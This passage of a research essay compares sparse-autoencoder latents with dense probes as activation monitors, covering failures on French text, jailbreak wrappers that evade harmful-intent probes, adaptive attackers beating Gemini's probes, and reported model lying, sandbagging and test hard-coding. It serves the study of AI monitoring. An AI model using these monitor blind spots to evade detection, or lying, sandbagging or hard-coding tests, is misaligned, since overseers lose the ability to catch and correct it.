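The eight covariate-shift tests, each with 300 test examples, bear most directly on unfamiliar combinations. In three, the researchers changed the language of the prompts. In three others, they altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The last two used deliberately extreme versions of a grammar task and an entailment task.

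One of the language tasks is to recognise the phrase "living room" in English text. Latent 122774, in a dictionary with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, seems ideal. Its automatically generated label is "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", and its AUC on English prompts is 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They also asked GPT-4o to translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each translation. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one.

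A latent that never fired on the French prompts would have an AUC of 0.5, so this one must still have fired on some of them. For a latent that is simply on or off,

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{r - a}{2},$$

where $r$ is the share of positives on which it fires and $a$ the share of negatives. An AUC of 0.64 then means a gap of 28 percentage points. French has several terms for a living room and the researchers tested one translation, which might explain the remaining signal. If false alarms were rare, the latent missed roughly 70 percent of the French cases.

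This resembles situation 3, in which an attribute (here "living room") and an entity (the French language) are each familiar but their combination is new. Gemma's training data presumably included plenty of French text about living rooms, but the labelled examples that led the researchers to this latent were all in English. The researchers could not tell from those examples whether the latent represented living rooms or only the English phrase "living room", and the latent's label didn't mention English either.

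The dictionary may well contain another latent that fires on the French phrase, but an engineer would need French examples to find it. The dense probe was also trained only on English, yet dense probes did better on average across the eight shifts. This is possibly because the model represents a concept partly along a direction shared by several languages, which a dense probe can detect even if none of the chosen latents does.

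### Bad latents or spurious ones

An SAE probe that uses several latents could fail in French because it relies on latents that only happened to correlate with "living room" in the English training data, or because the relevant latent itself stops working. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by pruning, on three tasks where SAE probes had performed poorly under the shift.

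1. Take the eight latents with the largest difference in average value.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a label for each one from texts on which it fires.
3. Have OpenAI's o1 model rank the labels by relevance to the task, with latents that look spurious under the shift at the bottom.
4. Train probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

If spurious latents were the main problem, removing them from the probe should recover most of the lost AUC. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on French "living room" prompts by only 0.024, and on a question-and-answer entailment task by 0.052. On the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, the AUC changed by 0.077. The paper's main text calls this change an increase but concludes from it that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists the task as the only one where pruning failed,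 so "increases" is almost certainly a slip for "decreases".

Spurious latents thus explain at most a small part of the loss. For "living room", pruning recovered 0.024 while the best latent had lost 0.35, so the main problem was the latent that the engineer would have trusted most. Oddly, the latent that o1 ranked last, for laboratory equipment and materials, had a French AUC of 0.65, slightly above the living-room latent's 0.64. The researchers suspect that the labels were poor or that the test set has a quirk that this latent picks up.

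Spurious latents were a bigger problem on ordinary English data. When the researchers searched for the best single latent for each task, a latent for strings of numbers separated Obama-era headlines from others with an AUC of 0.78. A latent labelled as mathematical notation reached 0.99 on news topics, apparently by responding to text length. In distinguishing human from ChatGPT texts, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation reached 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. A monitor built on that latent would miss AI-written text that doesn't end with one.

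The dense probe for the same task had learned a similar shortcut. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The latent still made the flaw easier to notice, because public tools already show what each latent fires on.

One result favoured a single latent over the dense probe. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. All three detectors had about the same accuracy on the whole test set, but on the disputed sentences, one latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which agreed with it considerably more often than the dense probe did. The single latent may have done better there because a detector with few adjustable weights has less room to learn the mistakes in its labels.

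### Pooling over tokens

A phone number can appear anywhere in a message, so a probe that reads only the last token may be a poor model of a real monitor. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, a classifier that used each latent's highest value across all tokens did slightly better than one that used the highest value of each activation coordinate. But single coordinates generally don't represent concepts, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works badly for activations.

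They re-ran the comparison on 60 randomly chosen tasks with a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe. For activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$ at the tokens of a prompt, its score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{s} e^{h_s \cdot q}}.$$

Training fits both $v$, a concept direction as in an ordinary dense probe, and $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets. On a task about whether a place is in Manhattan, the attention probe's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the dense probe on the last token. On a hate-speech task, it was 0.81, compared with 0.72.

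| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | Share of tasks the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled, whichever validates better | Last token or attention-pooled, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain came from letting one side read more tokens than the other. Some of the gain remained, since 8.7 percent is four times 2.2 percent, but the counts are small, as the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks.

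### Concepts taken from the dictionary's own labels

In the 113 tasks, people chose the concepts without regard to what the SAE had learned. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave SAEs an apparently easier test. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly detects it. GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for each concept. The test examples include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative could be a text about savings accounts at a bank.

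| Detector | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 |
| A language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The latent whose label supplied the concept did far worse than the dense probe. Using labelled examples to pick the latent closed about nine tenths of the gap, so the dictionary usually had a decent detector under a different label. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result to the labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. Still, an engineer who searches a dictionary by label and switches on the latent that comes up would get a result close to the bottom row. The word-count classifier scored 0.914, which suggests that vocabulary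 alone often identifies the concept in the generated texts and is a reason for caution about the test itself.

The gap between the dense probe and the latent chosen by label widened when positives were rare. The researchers added 3,600 negative examples per concept, which cut the share of positives to about 1 percent, and measured F1 at the best threshold. On layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the probe's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68, and the latent's fell from 0.77 to 0.28. Flagging every text in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.67, so the latent's original score was only 0.10 above that baseline.

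### SAEBench and tests with known concepts

SAEBench also includes k-sparse probing, with one, two or five latents on five datasets. Karvonen and colleagues report noisy scores within a narrow range, which makes it hard to compare designs. Every SAE still clearly beat the 0.65 scored by a probe on the same number of raw activation coordinates. Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual values of L0. Plain ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, had the best single-latent scores of all when their L0 was above 200.

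*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows how noisy these scores are. With one latent per task, a single run of the five-dataset test can distinguish two SAEs only if their accuracies differ by at least about 0.035. A later version of the test uses the 113 datasets and needs a difference of only 0.004. It was the most reliable measure Chanin examined, but it was still poor at distinguishing variants of one design. On a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents, average accuracy was 76 percent with one latent and 80 percent with five.

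Results on the small set of tasks do not always carry over to the large one. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beat all available alternatives on SAEBench's original probing tasks but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Matryoshka SAEs were among the eight, so the design that most reduced first-letter absorption on Gemma brought no clear gain on the 113 datasets.

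*SynthSAEBench* (2026), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, makes it less likely that mislabelled examples or badly posed tasks explain why SAE probes trail dense probes. Every label is correct because the benchmark's artificial activations are built from 16,384 known concepts, some of which are arranged in a hierarchy. Dense probes for the 4,096 most common concepts reached a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The artificial concepts add up linearly, which suits dense probes, but SAEs assume this too.

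Chanin used the same artificial data to test what can be inferred about a dictionary from a good probing score. Probes using 16 latents ($k = 16$) detected single concepts with more than 99 percent accuracy on almost every trained SAE. Yet the average cosine similarity between latents and the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A high score at $k = 16$ is therefore weak evidence that any single latent would be a reliable monitor.

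Some of these artificial tasks had a logical combination as their target, such as "concept 17 and concept 1,098 are both present" (situation 4). With 16-latent probes, the quality of the dictionary had a rank correlation of 0.87 with scores on combinations and 0.49 with scores on single concepts. With one latent, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.70. Combinations seem to reveal flaws in the dictionary that single concepts no longer reveal when the probe uses 16 latents.

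### Objections and a positive result

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post argued that even an ideal SAE, with one perfect latent for every concept in the model, might still do worse than dense probes on the 113 tasks. All the probes read the same layer, and the model may represent a concept cleanly only at some other layer. It may not represent some targets, such as entailment, as a direction at any layer. Other targets may combine so many basic concepts that 16 or even 128 latents cannot cover them. In each case, a dense probe can still combine many weak signals. Someone who replied agreed that the fixed layer favours dense probes somewhat, but expected the effect to be small. Nobody in the exchange had tested this by adding probes from several layers to the quiver of probing methods.

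The objection matters a lot for judging whether SAEs describe a model correctly. It matters less for a monitor, which can add up weak clues as long as it keeps working on new data. It also doesn't explain why the living-room latent, which had an AUC of 0.99 at the chosen layer, failed in French.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a clear advantage for latents over dense probes. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens of a text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. They then fit a logistic regression to these binary values for the entire dictionary. On toxic comments in several languages, it reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for dense probes.

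But those dense probes used only the last token, so the comparison has the same imbalance that inflated the SAE win rate in the pooling experiment. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried on-off values, their SAE probes got worse. This was not a replication, because they used 128 latents and took each latent's highest value, while Gallifant and colleagues used the whole dictionary and sums. Testing the full-dictionary classifier against an attention-pooled probe would be more informative than either result.

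Language was a problem here too, as classifiers trained on English comments had 15 to 20 percent lower F1 on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained in those languages. This failure was milder than the living-room latent's, and a classifier on the whole dictionary can use any latents that the languages share. Its peak score was also the highest, but its scores varied more across languages and layers than those of dense probes.

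### What an average AUC hides

Almost all of these results are averages, and average AUC can hide a rare gap just as average recall can. If one divides the positive examples into groups, the overall AUC is exactly

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_g p_g\,\text{AUC}_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of positives in group $g$ and $\text{AUC}_g$ is that group's AUC against all the negatives. Suppose 1 percent of the texts about living rooms are in French, and the latent scores 0.64 on those and 0.99 on the rest. The overall AUC falls by 0.0035. In a test set of average size with balanced classes, the French texts would number about ten.

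The 113 tasks therefore do not show whether latents have more gaps on rare combinations than dense probes do. A dense probe could have an equally large blind spot and still score higher on average, and an SAE probe could score lower on average without having any blind spot. The researchers found the gap in latent 122774 because they made every test prompt French.

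## Harmful intent and deception: latents against dense probes

The living-room latent failed when the phrase appeared in French. People who want a model's help with something harmful can deliberately cause a similar shift by wording the request unlike anything in a monitor's training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on latents with dense probes on such requests. They expected a probe on a few latents to work better on new wording, because a dense probe has more freedom to fit chance patterns in its training data. The dense probe did better, which contributed to the team's decision to deprioritize basic research on SAEs.

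### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

The target was harmful intent, meaning that the user asks the model to do or enable something harmful, whether or not the model complies. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in extra text, mostly role-play, meant to stop a model from refusing. They also placed harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that the dangerous vocabulary stayed but a correct answer did no harm.

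This makes the target a conjunction, as in situation 4. A latent for dangerous vocabulary alone would presumably also fire on the word-counting tasks.

The training set had 4,046 examples, and a validation set of the same kind had 1,014. The OOD set had another 3,850 examples and used two wrappers and two harmless tasks that were not in training. Its prompts also came from other collections, including AdvBench (a set of harmful requests) and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. All monitors read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

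| Monitor | Familiar data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit even the training set | Worse than the dense probe |
| k-sparse probe, about 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |

The method of choosing latents does not seem to be the cause, since ranking them by difference in average value gave much the same results as using a penalty on the weights. The choice of token also mattered little. Taking the highest value over the whole prompt worked about as well as reading only the token that ends the user's message.

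The SAE's training data mattered more. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user messages, not on conversations that included the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training a new SAE on conversations alone worked about as well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, though the measurements were noisy.

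The OOD score doesn't isolate the effect of the wrappers, because the harmless tasks and the prompt collections changed at the same time. Because it is an average, it could also hide a failure on one wrapper.

### How a sum of latents can fail on a new wrapper

A k-sparse probe can fail on such data even if every latent works. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A dictionary has one latent for dangerous content, one for each wrapper and one for each harmless task. The danger latent fires at half strength on wrapped requests, which contain a lot of other text. As in DeepMind's data, only harmful requests come in wrappers, so training gives the known wrapper's latent a positive weight. The probe computes

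$$s = f_{\text{danger}} + f_{\text{known wrapper}} - 2f_{\text{known task}}$$

and raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds 1.5.

| Input | Active latents | k-sparse score | Dense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | danger 2 | 2 (alarm) | 2 (alarm) |
| Harmful request in the known wrapper | danger 1, known wrapper 1 | 2 (alarm) | 2 (alarm) |
| Dangerous text in the known harmless task | danger 2, known task 1 | 0 | 0 |
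| Harmful request in a new wrapper | danger 1, new wrapper 1 | 1 (missed) | 1.6 (alarm) |
| Dangerous text in a new harmless task | danger 2, new task 1 | 2 (false alarm) | 0.8 |

The latents for the new wrapper and the new task fire correctly, but they never fired during the probe's training, so the probe could not learn weights for them. A classifier trained on the whole dictionary would have the same problem.

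The dense probe in the last column has weights $w = d + r - 2t$, where $d$, $r$ and $t$ are perpendicular unit directions for danger, the known wrapper and the known task. The directions of the new and known wrappers have a cosine similarity of 0.6, as do the directions of the two tasks. This overlap is enough for the dense probe to classify every case correctly. A probe that applied the same weights to the reconstruction would also classify every case correctly, because it also uses latents that never activated during training. If the new wrapper did not overlap with the known one, all three probes would miss the request.

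### What the reconstruction loses

Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstructions, and it still did worse than the dense probe. The table gives the loss in AUC.

| Dictionary | Training set | Familiar test data | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

This probe did almost as well as the dense probe on familiar data, but on OOD data its AUC was about 0.95, compared with 0.999 for the dense probe. Because the latent probe can use every latent, the choice of latents cannot explain the gap. The most direct explanation is that some of the information the dense probe used is in the reconstruction error, which the latents do not capture.

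The size of that part is uncertain because the researchers trained a new probe on the reconstructions. The new probe may have learned a direction that works only for the training wrappers, even if the reconstructions also preserved a better one. Applying the dense probe's own weights to the reconstructions would avoid this problem.

SAEs may also reconstruct unusual text less well. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that reconstruction error and the number of spurious active latents both rose as researchers added typos to a text. If unfamiliar wrappers have a similar effect, a dictionary would lose the most information on the inputs an attacker would choose.

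A good reconstruction does not guarantee useful latents either. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder. Suppose latent $z_1$ carries the signal for a concept and $z_2$ carries something unrelated. Replacing them with $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and rotating the decoder to match, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A probe on both latents performs as well as before, but each latent alone now mixes the signal with unrelated content.

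For a monitor, a loss of 0.05 in AUC can matter a great deal. If the monitor may raise false alarms on a share $a$ of harmless inputs, its AUC guarantees only that

$$\text{recall} \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUC}}{a}.$$

At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an AUC of 0.999 guarantees a recall of at least 90 percent, but an AUC of 0.95 doesn't guarantee any minimum recall. Even a dense probe with a high AUC can have low recall when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of cases with false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when false alarms were limited to 1 percent.

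### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why sparse probes on latents did worse, and suspect that several apply at once.

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect dictionary would then give a poor sparse probe.
2. It may be such a function, but the SAE has not learned those concepts cleanly.
3. Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
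4. The dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the training data as well as it represents the real signal, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real signal.

The loss on reconstructions is the best evidence that the dictionary is missing directions. The effect of fine-tuning also suggests that the dictionary is partly responsible for the gap. Fine-tuning closed half of the gap without changing the target, so that half can't be due to harmful intent being too complex. But it reduced the OOD loss on reconstructions by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. If the two measurements are comparable, most of the benefit came from cleaner latents rather than recovered information.

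An early version of the data contained accidental patterns. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before making the comparison, and the removal also helped the dense probe.

Other patterns may have remained, since selecting latents by contrast often picks ones that respond to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few tokens associated with those latents into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 percent of the selected latents.

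The data don't show whether the rest of the gap comes from a complex target or from unclean latents. The dense probe may have found one clean direction for harmful intent, or it may have added up many weak clues. A gap can appear without a complex target, since dense probes also beat every SAE on the single artificial concepts of *SynthSAEBench*.

Another experiment could narrow this down by training a k-sparse probe and a probe on the reconstruction, using data that includes examples of the test wrappers. If the k-sparse probe did well, the latents were adequate and the original training data had led to the wrong choice or weighting of them. If only the probe on the reconstruction did well, the dictionary had spread the information over too many latents. If neither probe did well, the dictionary had lost the information.

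Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed that the study tests SAEs. He argued that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts. The experiment would then test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. If Marks is right, better dictionaries alone will not produce better sparse monitors.

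Marks would consider it a fairer test if people chose which latents a probe can use, based on their understanding of those latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, with language models as the judges instead of people, but it recovered little of the performance their probes had lost on French text.

### Deception

A monitor for deception has to detect something about the model itself, because the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Latents with promising labels may not help. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models into a party game at a point where lying about their secret role was the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once. Gemma Scope latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the expected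 latents, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

Labels like these describe texts about deception, and a model can lie without writing about lying. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they had no dense probe for comparison. Their result also doesn't show that the dictionary lacked a signal for lying. In a second experiment, on insider trading, latents did separate responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the latents that differed most concerned things like trade execution and quantity fields, which a person could also have identified by reading the text.

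Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that dense linear probes on activations detected deception better than probes on latents.

With logistic regression, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that a dense probe and a probe on SAE latents performed nearly equally, but both scored low. The dense probe used activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, and the other used all 131,072 latents of an SAE at the same layer. They trained both probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie.

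| Kind of lie | AUC, dense | AUC, latents | Recall, dense | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, as instructed | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

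Most of these AUCs are close to chance, and an AUC of 0.35 means that lies tended to score lower than honest answers. At the default threshold, the probe on latents had lower recall for every kind of lie.

The researchers report that latents performed on par with dense probes except in the two hazardous settings, where latents improved some individual scores. The evidence for this exception is weak, because none of the seven detection methods they compared gained more than 0.01 AUC in either setting. For denials of hazardous knowledge, all seven AUCs fell, although one method's recall rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

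The dictionary does not seem to have been the main problem. To estimate an upper bound, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether it had just been deceptive, then trained probes on its activations and latents at that point, using half of each test set. AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, and the two types of probe never differed by more than 0.03. The latents therefore preserved most of the available signal, but the earlier training on some kinds of lie had not taught either type of probe to recognise the others.

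An SAE for another model lost far more. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe's margin, its raw score, into the part that comes from the SAE's reconstruction and the part that comes from the reconstruction error:

$$\underbrace{w \cdot h}_{3.84} = \underbrace{w \cdot \hat{h}}_{1.00} + \underbrace{w \cdot e}_{2.84}.$$

The error thus accounted for 74 percent of the margin. Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructions, but almost none of its predictions on the original activations.

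This figure comes from a side check; the paper's main experiment concerns a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. The side check used a probe on layer 20 of Qwen3-8B to detect reward hacking in code, and the probe separated correct programs from programs that hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. Tiwari and colleagues treat the result as a boundary case and a warning to check that a dictionary preserves a probe's signal before drawing conclusions from the dictionary's latents.

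The 74 percent is a share of the margin, not the share of cases missed. If the reconstruction shrank every score to 26 percent of its value, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, and a lower threshold would restore the missed alarms. If it mainly shrank the scores of hacked programs, the AUC would fall. The published split doesn't show which happened.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that much of an SAE's error consists of linear concepts that the dictionary has not learned. If the reward-hacking signal is one of these concepts, an SAE trained on more code of this kind might recover it.

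### Dense probes on unseen collections of harmful requests

Dense probes have detected harmful requests in unfamiliar data with an AUC of 0.999, but in another study they missed most of them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations, using one collection of harmful prompts and Alpaca's harmless instructions, and then tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench. With Gemma 3 4B, accuracy fell from about 99 percent on familiar data to between 7.5 and 34 percent on the two test collections. Across all seven models in the study, accuracy on these collections ranged from 0 to 43 percent. Both contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy here is the same as recall.

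Wang and colleagues then tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the same prompts, the classifiers correctly passed at least 83 percent of them. Alarming words also caused errors, with the classifiers flagging 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

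These failures are compatible with DeepMind's result, because the training data differed. DeepMind trained on HarmBench, whose harmful prompts are all instructions and probably resemble AdvBench's requests in the activations a probe reads. DeepMind also removed formatting differences, and its training data included harmless tasks that contained dangerous text, which penalised any probe that relied on vocabulary.

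Wang and colleagues used the usual public datasets without such precautions. One of them, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions. A classifier trained on it may have learned to treat question phrasing as a sign of harm, which would make it miss the instructions in HarmBench. This would be the reverse of the pattern DeepMind's question-mark latent showed.

The studies also used different metrics, accuracy at a fixed threshold in one and AUC in the other. Suppose harmless prompts score between −3 and −2, and harmful prompts of an unfamiliar kind score between −1.5 and −0.5. With the threshold at 0, recall is zero even though the AUC is 1. A badly placed threshold may explain some of the collapse, and a new threshold would fix that part. The alarms about bread suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. The choice of layer probably matters less, since the classifiers found only 23 to 46 percent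 of AdvBench's prompts whether they read the first, middle or last layer.

### Training data that helps dense probes generalise

If a dense probe works only on kinds of input that resemble its training data, the main question is how many kinds a developer has to cover. Checkervarty (2026) measured this on Gemma 3 27B in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The probes in the table were trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others.

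| Target | AUC on other kinds, generated examples | AUC on other kinds, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could injure someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply does what the user asked | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For harmful replies, most of the test data paired a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt, so recognising the topic did not help. No kind of conversation was hard to learn by itself. With examples of the right kind, a probe typically made half of its possible improvement after 7 to 11 generated samples. A few examples of each kind of conversation a monitor will be used on may therefore help more than hundreds more of a single kind, but a developer has to know those kinds in advance.

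Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that a probe can miss an unfamiliar kind of deception even when the model's activations contain the information needed to detect it. They trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. They then used labelled target examples to choose about 15 principal components of the training activations, and retrained the probe on the role-playing data using only those components. The AUCs rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The full probe had relied on directions specific to role-playing.

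They also tried choosing components without any target examples. A language model described each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, then rated how well it would generalise to other settings. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. This is close to the test Marks proposed, with principal components in place of latents. It gives some support to DeepMind's original idea that restricting a probe to a few meaningful directions can help it generalise. The study covers one model and one training set, so it is unclear how often this would work.

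Even with more varied data, linear probes may fail on new combinations of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a geometric reason why this can happen when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

More training examples of kinds already in the data can also help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether the model had stated something it believed to be false. Their probes got better at recognising sabotage by AI agents when trained on more transcripts. Every training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the improvement came from having more examples per family. The strongest probes, which reached an AUC of 0.987 on one sabotage benchmark, are small neural networks that read several layers and many tokens, so their success is weak evidence of how well a linear probe on one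 activation would work.

Google DeepMind has since put probes into Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens, instead of averaging over the whole prompt, largely fixed this. Handling other differences between training data and later prompts also required varied training data, and jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained difficult. Passing uncertain cases, less than 10 percent of the total, to a language model led to fewer missed attacks than using the language model alone. None of these changes significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

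## A test with combinations withheld from training

*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a paper first posted in March 2026 by Vitória Barin Pacela, Shruti Joshi and colleagues, describes an experiment that can isolate the effect of a new combination, which the tests on harmful requests cannot do. The researchers built artificial activations from known concepts and withheld certain combinations until the test. This is situation 3, in which a monitor was trained on two concepts separately but never together.

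### Three concepts and one missing pair

The smallest version of the test has three concepts, and each activation consists of two numbers. Every input contains two of the concepts, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. Training inputs contain concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and test inputs contain concepts 1 and 3. The monitor should raise an alarm when concept 1's strength is above 0.5.

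Barin Pacela and colleagues point out that a detector for concept 1 can score well by responding to concept 2, because concept 1 never appears in training without it. Similarly, a classifier trained on harmful questions may have learned to look for question phrasing. In the three-concept version, every training input contains concept 2, so responding to concept 2 doesn't help. But a detector can instead use concept 3 as a sign that concept 1 is absent.

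A small calculation shows the effect. Let the three concepts have directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, so that they sum to zero. A linear probe $w$ that is always right on concepts 1 and 2 has to ignore concept 2, which means $w \cdot d_2 = 0$. If $w \cdot d_1 = 1$, then $w \cdot d_3$ must be $-1$. With strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the probe gives these scores:

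| Concepts present | Score | Result with the threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | $z_1$ | Always right |
| 2 and 3 (training) | $-z_3$ | Always right |
| 1 and 3 (test) | $z_1 - z_3$ | Misses 75 percent of true cases |

Recall falls from 100 to 25 percent, and there are still no false alarms. Barin Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy of such a probe for a range of angles, and all the errors are misses in their set-up too.

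Adding examples of the missing pair to the training data would not fully solve this. To be right when concepts 1 and 3 appear together, the probe would have to be unaffected by concept 3 as well as concept 2, and no direction in a plane is perpendicular to both. A single ReLU latent has the same limitation, since it also computes one weighted sum before setting negative values to zero. But the activation does contain enough information to recover the answer. Each pair of concepts occupies its own third of the plane, so one can identify the pair and then solve for the two strengths.

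An SAE trained on the two familiar pairs did not learn to do this. The researchers gave its encoder an extra layer of 256 units, which made it nearly perfect on the training pairs. On the test pair, it still represented every input as one of the combinations from training.

### Linearly represented but not linearly readable

The example separates two claims that people often treat as one. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define them as follows. Concepts are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of their directions, $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$. They are linearly readable (the paper's term is "accessible") if each concept $i$ also has a probe $b_i$ whose score is always close to $z_i$. That score is

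$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. A negative sum lowers the score and can cause a miss. When $k$ concepts are present, many small overlaps can have the same sign and add up, so each overlap has to be smaller than about $1/k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ has to grow with the square of $k$.

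A nonlinear method can do with far fewer. Barin Pacela and colleagues compare the two requirements for a million concepts, of which 100 are present at once:

| Way of reading the concepts | Dimensions, for $m$ concepts with $k$ present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | On the order of $k \log(m/k)$ are enough | About 920 |
| Linear | At least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary | About 20,000 |

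A common activation size is 4,096 numbers, which is well above the first figure and well below the second. If the example is realistic, an activation of this size can hold concepts that no set of linear probes can read reliably.

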